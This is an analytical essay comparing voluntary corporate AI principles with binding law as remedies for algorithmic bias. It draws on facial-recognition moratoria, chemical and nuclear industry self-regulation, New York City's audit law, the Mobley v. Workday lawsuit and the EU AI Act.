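| IBM | All general-purpose facial recognition, from 2020 | It won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that includes face matching |
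| Amazon | Police use of its software, for one year from 2020 | It extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 but now describes it more narrowly |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police until Congress passes a law, from 2020 | Congress has passed no such law, and in 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to its OpenAI service |
| Facebook | Recognising users in photographs, from 2021 | Its parent company, Meta, brought back face matching in 2024 to detect scam advertisements and recover accounts |

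IBM said its British contract was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance or racial profiling. IBM had made that distinction in 2020, but many people who read the headlines would have thought it had left facial recognition for good.

Amazon's case shows that the effect of a voluntary commitment can depend on its exact wording. Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported that the pause would continue "until further notice". In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis software. S.T.O.P. (2024), a New York civil rights group, accused Amazon of breaking its promise. Amazon replied that the moratorium had always covered only police use of the face-comparison feature in criminal investigations.

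Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared this answer with Amazon's announcement and terms of service. The announcement, on 10 June 2020, referred simply to "police use" of Amazon's facial recognition. The limit to criminal investigations first appears in archived copies of the terms from 26 June. Amazon may still have kept its promise, since the Justice Department listed the FBI's purpose as finding things such as weapons and nudity, which Rekognition can do without comparing faces. The FBI declined to say which features it could use, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon did.

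Most of these restrictions have at least partly lasted, but they had less effect on policing. Pisani, of the Associated Press, noted in 2021 that most police departments bought facial recognition from lesser-known companies. Clearview, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, is now among the suppliers that American police use most. A company that withdraws alone can keep its own product out of a harmful use, but its customers can go elsewhere unless a law stops them. Six years after the companies paused, legislators were still reintroducing a bill that would make federal agencies get explicit permission from Congress before using such systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

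### What the chemical industry's pledge achieved

AI principles are too recent to have much of a track record, but the chemical industry has had similar norms for more than 30 years. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to promise to follow principles and codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and talking to neighbours. At first, companies assessed their own progress, and the association had no outside inspectors and did not expel companies for falling short.

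King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care became cleaner. They used the annual reports of toxic releases that US law requires from factories, covering about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's reported pollution, weighted by toxicity, with an estimate of what a plant of its size and line of business would normally release. They then compared the results for plants whose owners had joined the program and those whose owners had not.

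Companies that joined the programme tended to pollute more than similar companies that stayed out. King and Lenox found no evidence that joining made them improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that companies could use the programme as cover because nobody punished them for doing little. Their study supports the criticism that voluntary norms are toothless, and it has a comparison group, which the studies of AI principles lack.

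The result is limited because factories estimate their own releases. The industry as a whole also became cleaner over the period, and if Responsible Care raised expectations for every chemical company, comparing members with non-members would miss that effect. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reached a similar conclusion with data up to 2001 and a method that accounted for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

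In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that membership made an accident at a plant about 69% less likely. So the programme seems to have failed on pollution but succeeded on accidents, with the same members and no outside inspection in either case. A plausible explanation is that companies have their own reasons to follow good advice about explosions, which destroy their plants and kill their workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

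Biased rejections by a hiring tool are more like the pollution, so Responsible Care suggests that a promise with no outside check would do little for rejected applicants.

### What outside checks add

Responsible Care later required its members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. The chemical industry evidently decided that self-assessment was not enough, or at least that the public would no longer accept it.

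To be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a company must let an outside auditor check its procedures, but the standard sets no limit on pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, compared certified and uncertified plants among more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution in the United States. Certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for the plants' earlier pollution and legal records. Certification therefore appears to have reduced pollution, even though it is a fairly weak check.

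Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this in an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where the state already required such factories to hire a pollution auditor. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid the auditor from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Auditors in the ordinary system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Those in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

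These audits were compulsory, so the experiment is not evidence that voluntary norms work, but it does suggest how to design a voluntary fairness seal. If each hiring vendor picks and pays its own bias auditor, the results are likely to flatter the vendor. Vendors could instead pay into a common fund that assigns the auditors.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied US factories covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency offered lighter penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Companies that made this commitment were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or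 had a poor record of compliance.

The finding about threats gives defenders of voluntary norms some support, since a company that volunteers may be more committed than one that regulators have threatened. But the companies that volunteered and improved were the ones regulators watched closely, and those that most needed reform were the least likely to follow through on their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

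Nuclear power is probably the best example of an industry that policed itself well. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's reactors. Joseph Rees described how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute gave each plant a confidential rating and read out the ratings at a meeting of chief executives, and insurers took its findings into account. When the owners of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania ignored repeated criticism, the institute wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990.

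Even in the nuclear industry, voluntary norms were backed by a federal regulator that could close a reactor, and had already closed Peach Bottom when the institute wrote its letter. The companies also believed that another serious accident anywhere could put all of them out of business. A vendor of hiring software is unlikely to see a rival's biased tool as such a serious threat to its own business.

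### How a weak norm can gain force

Few AI norms have anything like these checks. *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Gutierrez and Marchant, 2021) covers 634 sets of voluntary AI norms that companies, governments and other organisations had issued by the end of 2019. Only about three in ten had any publicly stated mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The share with real penalties must be smaller, since implementation can mean just a training course or a committee. Governments helped to write many of these norms, so the lack of enforcement isn't limited to companies.

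A norm without penalties can still matter if others, such as critics and employees, hold the company to it, as S.T.O.P. tried to do with Amazon. This works best when someone has evidence of whether the company kept its promise. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues reported that speech-recognition software from five large companies, including Microsoft, made nearly twice as many errors with black speakers as with white ones. In 2022 Microsoft published its internal Responsible AI Standard, which turns its principles into requirements for its engineers. It said at the time that the study had led it to re-examine its testing. It had found that its tests did not cover enough varieties of speech, and it had brought in a specialist in language and society to help collect better data.

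Microsoft's account fits the defenders' case. Outsiders found a bias, and a company with a fairness principle changed its procedures. But Microsoft was describing its own conduct, and it did not say how far the gap had closed. Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM had also made some public commitment to fairness by then, so the principle alone does not explain which companies acted.

Buyers can make a voluntary standard a condition of sale, as Ford and General Motors did in 1999 when they required their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. Large buyers of AI could likewise require a test for bias, and the British government has come close to doing so. British police search about 19 million custody photographs with an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent evaluation reports that, in limited circumstances, this algorithm is more likely to return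 wrong matches for some demographic groups.

The Home Office had meanwhile chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia, in an open competition. According to a Home Office *Summary* (2025), it chose partly on how well bidders' software performed in its own test environment. Independent testers then found settings at which the new algorithm was highly accurate and showed no significant difference between groups. A vendor that wants such a contract has a commercial reason to reduce bias, even if it doesn't care about its ethics principles.

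The process has been slow. The government commissioned the tests in late 2023, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says police forces can start using the new algorithm in 2027. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the existing algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a *Guardian* story.

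A buyer may also care about other things more than fairness. The *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that police leaders had raised the algorithm's threshold for a match to reduce bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. British public bodies, unlike most private employers buying a hiring tool, have a legal duty to consider equality, so the police are a favourable case for this mechanism.

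Principles can also become law, and privacy is the best precedent. In 1973, a US government committee proposed a set of fair information practices, including people's right to see and correct records about themselves. In 1980, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted similar non-binding guidelines. European legislators built on the same ideas in a 1995 directive and then in the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and allows large fines. The OECD guidelines influenced binding law even though a critic in 1985 could fairly have called them weak.

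AI principles have moved faster. The OECD adopted its own in May 2019, including human-centred values and fairness, and the G20 countries endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD. Its preamble also refers to the seven principles of the EU's expert group, one of which covers diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The Act bans most uses of emotion recognition at work and in schools, two years after Microsoft stopped selling such features.

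This is weaker support for corporate principles than it may seem. Governments adopted the OECD principles, and the European Commission appointed the expert group, although some of its members came from companies. Nobody has shown that the Act would look different if Google and Microsoft had never published principles. European legislators could also draw on decades of discrimination and product-safety law. Voluntary norms probably helped them agree on a vocabulary, which matters when 27 countries negotiate a text, but that is a smaller contribution than causing the law.

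### What the successes have in common

In the clearest successes, someone outside the company could measure the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only a set of photographs and a developer account with each company. The nuclear institute could send inspectors into a reactor, and the Home Office could run bidders' software on its own images. The law required Responsible Care's members to report their toxic releases, but the programme sent nobody to check whether they followed its codes.

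The harm would also have hurt the companies themselves. Software that gets black customers' speech or women's faces wrong is a worse product, and a reactor accident would have hurt every operator. Where the harm fell mainly on outsiders, as with chemical pollution, promises did little until someone checked them. The withdrawals fit this pattern too. Companies gave up features that brought in little money or attracted a lot of criticism, and none of the companies discussed here gave up its main product.

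In most cases where voluntary norms worked, a public authority oversaw the companies. The nuclear regulator could close plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency inspected the factories in Short and Toffel's study. Gender Shades is the main exception, since the companies improved without any specific legal threat. It is therefore the defenders' best example, but it supports public testing by outsiders more than it supports principles.

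The hiring vendor does badly on most of these conditions, and researchers can't usually buy access to its tool. Access may be improving in one respect, because some employers now screen CVs with general-purpose language models that anyone can test. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) gave three such models more than 500 CVs under different names, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests. Like Buolamwini and Gebru, they didn't need any vendor's permission, and they could test newer versions for improvement. A specialist vendor that keeps its tool private can still avoid such a test unless a customer or a law requires it.

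## Does binding law do better against algorithmic bias?

Most critics of AI principles want binding law, partly because a court can force a vendor to hand over evidence about a hiring tool that the vendor could otherwise keep from researchers. But laws can also be vague, badly aimed or poorly enforced, so they should be judged by the same criteria as voluntary promises: whether they set a clear boundary, whether breaking them has consequences, and whether they reduce bias.

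### How discrimination law reaches an algorithm

The main US discrimination statutes don't mention algorithms, but they cover algorithms through the disparate impact rule. The Supreme Court established this rule in 1971 in a case about Duke Power, a North Carolina company that required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for jobs that people without them were doing well. In 1991 Congress wrote the rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on job discrimination. Applicants must first show that a particular practice causes a significant gap between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary to the business. If that defense succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally good alternative that would have discriminated less.

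The worse version of the hiring tool described earlier would probably fail at this last stage. The employer could point out that 80% of the tool's picks were qualified, but the same was true of the original version, which missed far fewer qualified people in group B. The applicants would not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

European law has a similar rule, the ban on indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, concludes that this ban covers many discriminatory effects of algorithms. A company can, however, defend a disparity between groups that has an "objective and reasonable" justification, and what counts as one depends on the circumstances. The law is therefore also vague in some cases. But unlike a company principle, it gives a judge the authority to settle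 a disputed case and publish reasons that guide later ones.

In December 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled that the food-delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated through the algorithm that ranked its riders. The algorithm marked riders down for missing a booked shift whatever the reason, so it treated riders who were ill or on strike the same as those who had no good reason for missing it. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 to the unions that had sued.

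Binding law can also produce a numerical standard. In June 2022 the US Justice Department settled a case against Meta, Facebook's owner, over the system that chose which users saw housing advertisements. Meta paid only $115,054, the maximum penalty available, but it also agreed to bring the audience for these advertisements closer to the mix of people eligible to see them. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked the results. The corporate fairness principles described earlier include no metric, limit, deadline or outside reviewer.

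### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday is testing whether rejected applicants can hold a software vendor responsible. Derek Mobley, who sued in 2023, is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 onwards and was rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

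The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) rejected Workday's argument that discrimination statutes cover employers but not software vendors. The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand over to it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants. But a spreadsheet's maker isn't liable if an employer uses the program to sort applicants by date of birth and then rejects everyone over 40, because the program took no part in the decision.

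Lin used a hypothetical to show why vendors should be liable. Suppose a vendor designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically black college, and the employers using it don't know. Those employers haven't discriminated on purpose, so if the law didn't cover agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This reasoning partly solves the problem of developers who use contracts to pass responsibility to their customers.

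The ruling let the case continue but did not find that Workday's tools were biased, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Lin also dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Under Title VII, someone who proves only disparate impact can get remedies such as back pay or a court order, but not damages for emotional distress or punitive damages.

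The applicants have won most of the legal arguments since then. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim. In March 2026, as HR Dive reported, she ruled that the federal age statute protects applicants as well as employees from disparate impact. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. In June she also allowed claims under California law by people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the June ruling makes Workday answerable for its own conduct, so the applicants needn't first prove that its customers broke the law.

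The facts have been harder to establish. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse the applicants' request to represent much larger groups in claims about race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says the data it handed over contain no ages, and that the applicants' expert would not give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after the case began.

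Workday says that applicants described the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, since employers reject most applicants anyway. But the comparison could be turned into a useful test. If older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, at the 112 employers than at the others, that would suggest the features caused the difference, provided the two sets of employers were otherwise similar. Researchers might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates.

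Workday denies discriminating. It said in a statement that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it tests its products "as part of our Responsible AI program" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). A lawsuit can force a company to support such a statement with evidence, although the ruling mentioned earlier has narrowed the applicants' access to Workday's bias tests.

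### The federal retreat

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact rule that Mobley relies on. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. It had already moved to drop a case against Sheetz, a convenience store chain whose criminal-record checks allegedly excluded black, Native American and multiracial applicants at higher rates than white ones.

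The president can't repeal a statute, so individuals can still sue, but they have lost the support of the EEOC, which filed a brief in 2024 backing Mobley's argument that a vendor could be liable. The agency can also investigate an employer before any applicant suspects bias, while a private lawsuit requires someone who has noticed a problem and lawyers who can afford years of work. In a January 2026 order in Mobley's case, Lin (2026) complained of "troubling delays" and questioned whether his lawyers intended to invest the resources the evidence required.

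Enforcement by public agencies can end after an election, which is a problem for critics who want to replace company promises with law. It is harder for a new government to stop enforcement when the law lets victims sue.

### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to make bias in hiring tools visible with *Local Law 144 of 2021*. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or decide promotions must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The employer must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

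The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two. For each group it reports an impact ratio, the figure that the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8. If a tool gives people scores instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law sets no minimum ratio. The hiring tool in the earlier example has a ratio of 0.4, and an employer could publish this figure and lawfully keep using the tool.

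Few employers published audit reports or the required notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and, by November 2024, had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report.

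These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool largely makes the decision or outweighs the other factors, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its recruiters rely on their own judgement, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer whose audit goes badly also has a motive to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

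The published results look good, perhaps for that reason. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 distinct reports, and 96% of them were above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But when Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants whose race or sex was unknown, they found that many tools could be below it. Suppose a tool picks 100 of 200 white applicants and 45 of 100 black applicants, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 black applicants didn't state their race and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio is 0.6.

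The median test can also miss bias. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and 250 from each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But the employer may interview only the top 50, and 45 of those could come from one group.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, adds that the city left it to auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For example, an auditor can leave out some periods of past data as long as the report discloses this.

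Enforcement was also poor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. The agency found one breach among the 32 companies it examined, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency struggled most when employers had not disclosed that they used AI, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

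Under the law, an employer can owe up to $500 for a first breach and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate breach. An employer who used an unaudited tool for a year could owe more than half a million dollars. But Thrift (2026) writes in *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real* that for three years people widely viewed the law as "toothless", the same word that critics apply to voluntary principles.

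The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it could also lead employers to drop their hiring tools, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) suggests some already have. Dropping the software would help applicants only if the recruiters who replaced it were less biased.

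### Newer laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. A vendor must check its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable steps to prevent them. It must also keep technical records and design the tool so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell applicants when they use such a tool, and if a decision significantly affects an applicant, the applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in that decision. Fines for vendors can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

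The Act does not specify a fairness metric, and a vendor of hiring software can usually certify its own compliance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

Colorado's 2024 law went further than most. It would have required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and employers to assess their tools every year. The version that replaced it in May 2026 drops both requirements. It focuses on telling people when software influences an important decision, explaining bad outcomes, and letting them correct errors and have a person review the decision. A rejected applicant may find these rights more useful than a yearly assessment, but they don't require anyone to look for gaps in outcomes between groups.

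Illinois and California instead apply their ordinary discrimination laws to AI. In Illinois, an employer breaks the law if its use of AI in hiring has a discriminatory effect. Employers must also tell people that they use AI, and may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. A tool that penalised people for living far from the office, as in the lateness example at the start, could therefore be unlawful there. Under California's rules, a vendor can count as the employer's agent, and employers must keep the data from automated decisions for four years. Connecticut has taken a similar approach. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that, since October 2026, employers there can't defend a discrimination claim by blaming the AI.

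| Law | Main requirement for hiring tools | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal discrimination statutes | No unjustified disparate impact | In force, but mostly left to private lawsuits |
| New York City | A published bias audit every year | In force since 2023, with weak enforcement |
| California | No discrimination through automated tools, and four years of records | In force since October 2025 |
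| Illinois | No discriminatory effect from AI, and notice to applicants | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado | Notice, explanation and human review | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Checks for bias in data, records and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 |

Laws aimed at the most powerful AI models do little about bias. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes such as biological attacks or the loss of control over a model. They define catastrophic harm by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a model's rejection of a million qualified applicants would not count.

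### Do such laws change who gets hired?

The AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on bias, but older discrimination laws have a longer record. Heckman and Payner (1989) studied textile mills in South Carolina, where black workers held a small and stable share of the jobs from 1910 until 1964. Their share rose rapidly from 1965, the year Title VII took effect. Heckman and Payner considered other explanations, such as a shortage of white workers, and concluded that federal policy probably contributed a great deal to the rise. No study of voluntary AI principles has found a comparable effect.

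But the mills had openly excluded black workers, and inspectors could count who worked there. A law aimed at subtler discrimination can backfire. Several US states and cities have "ban the box" laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, partly to help black men find work. Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. At companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more replies than similar black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. Employers who could no longer see whether applicants had a criminal record seem to have guessed from their race. A law that required vendors to delete sensitive data but not to test the results could do similar harm.

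### The case against relying on law

Many people in the industry say that law is too slow for software. Mobley's case supports them, since Workday has probably changed its products many times since he first applied. The EU's rules for hiring tools will start to apply more than six years after the European Commission proposed them. But slowness is mainly a problem for laws that describe a particular technology. Title VII is from 1964, and Lin had no trouble applying it to machine learning, because it concerns what happens to applicants rather than how employers choose them.

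Critics of regulation also warn that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, as they seem to have done in New York. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), cited by Gerchick and colleagues, analysed public comments on the city's draft rules and found that industry lobbying had influenced which tools the law covered and helped keep age and disability out of the audits. Yet researchers could trace this influence because the city published the comments. When a company writes its own principles, it controls the whole text, and nobody outside sees the drafts.

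Another complaint is that law rewards paperwork. An employer in New York complies by publishing a table, whatever results it shows. Sellers also mentions Stanford research finding that a tool can pass an audit overall while systematically screening out particular groups. This is a good argument against laws that require only documents, but a weaker one against disparate-impact law, under which a company with perfect records can still lose a lawsuit.

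Small companies can fairly complain about the cost of an audit, which is about the same whether an employer hires five people or five thousand. Legislators can exempt small employers, as Title VII does for those with fewer than 15 workers, or set lower maximum fines for them, as the EU does. They can also let employers share an audit of the same tool, as New York does in some circumstances. But exemptions leave applicants to small employers with less protection, and an exempt employer may use the same software as a large one.

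Zuiderveen Borgesius favours additional rules for particular sectors over one law for all AI, because different values are at stake in each. Sector rules would also help with the conflict between fairness metrics, since a legislature could require hiring tools to find qualified people at similar rates in each group without imposing that test on bail decisions or medical scans.

### Audits, incident reports and liability

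Burnat and Davidson's model predicted that vendors would do little beyond meeting visible requirements. They compare several ways the law could change this, three of which deal directly with evidence or penalties.

| Design | How it would work for a hiring tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit rights | An independent auditor tests the tool and can see the vendor's data | The auditor may be too friendly, or nothing may follow from a bad result |
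| Incident reporting | The vendor must tell a regulator when it finds discrimination | The vendor may avoid looking |
| Liability for outcomes | The vendor pays if the tool causes unlawful harm | Applicants may never find out or be able to prove it |

In the model, strong audit rights are the most powerful single measure, but Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become another empty requirement. Auditors and the companies they check may both prefer a report that merely looks rigorous. Auditors therefore need real access, the right to publish, and a regulator who will act on what they find.

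Incident reporting suits aircraft and medical devices better than hiring, because a hiring tool's bias, unlike a plane crash, appears only when someone compares many applicants. Colorado's original law would have made companies report algorithmic discrimination within 90 days of discovering it, which would have given them a reason not to test for it. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it could cover discrimination, but it also gives companies a reason not to test. A better rule would make every vendor calculate its tool's selection rates for each group every year and report any ratio between groups that falls below a set level.

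Liability gives vendors a reason to prevent harm in whatever way is cheapest, without a regulator having to specify how. But someone still has to find the harm. In Mobley's case, the two sides argued even over how to check which applicants had applied to an employer using the AI features. According to HR Dive, Workday objected to showing applicants a list of its customers, saying this would be unfair to them and could harm its own competitive position. The plan was for an outside administrator to check applicants against a list of employers that had turned the features on.

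European applicants have less help from liability law. In October 2025, the European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to get evidence. The EU's revised rules on defective products now cover software, but discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim.

New York requires audits but attaches no penalty to a bad result. Its audits would work better combined with the penalties in the law Mobley sued under, and that law would work better with audits, since it required none that could have supplied the evidence in his case. If Workday's customers had been required to record applicants' ages and publish annual results for each age group, the two sides would have much less to argue about. But a company that expects to be sued over an honest audit will want a lenient auditor. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the auditors,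 as in the experiment with Indian factories.

### Where company standards fit

A law can't describe every hiring tool in detail, so companies still have to decide how to test their products. California's rules give them a reason to test well, because a court hearing a discrimination case can consider whether the company tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example had promised to keep racial gaps within five percentage points, and had then checked the tool every year and fixed it when it failed. Records of this work would help in the vendor's defence. If it had instead published a vague principle and tested nothing, the lack of evidence could count against it.

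This only partly corrects the problem described earlier, that companies take on more legal risk by making specific promises than by making vague ones. The same records could also be evidence that the vendor knew about a gap and didn't fix it.

The EU gives industry a more formal role. Standards bodies, whose committees include many experts from companies, are writing technical standards for the AI Act. A vendor that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies therefore help decide what "suitable steps" against bias means in practice, and a weak standard could make a binding duty close to voluntary. The European Commission can refuse to recognise a weak standard, and it can write the specifications itself if the committees fail to produce an adequate one.
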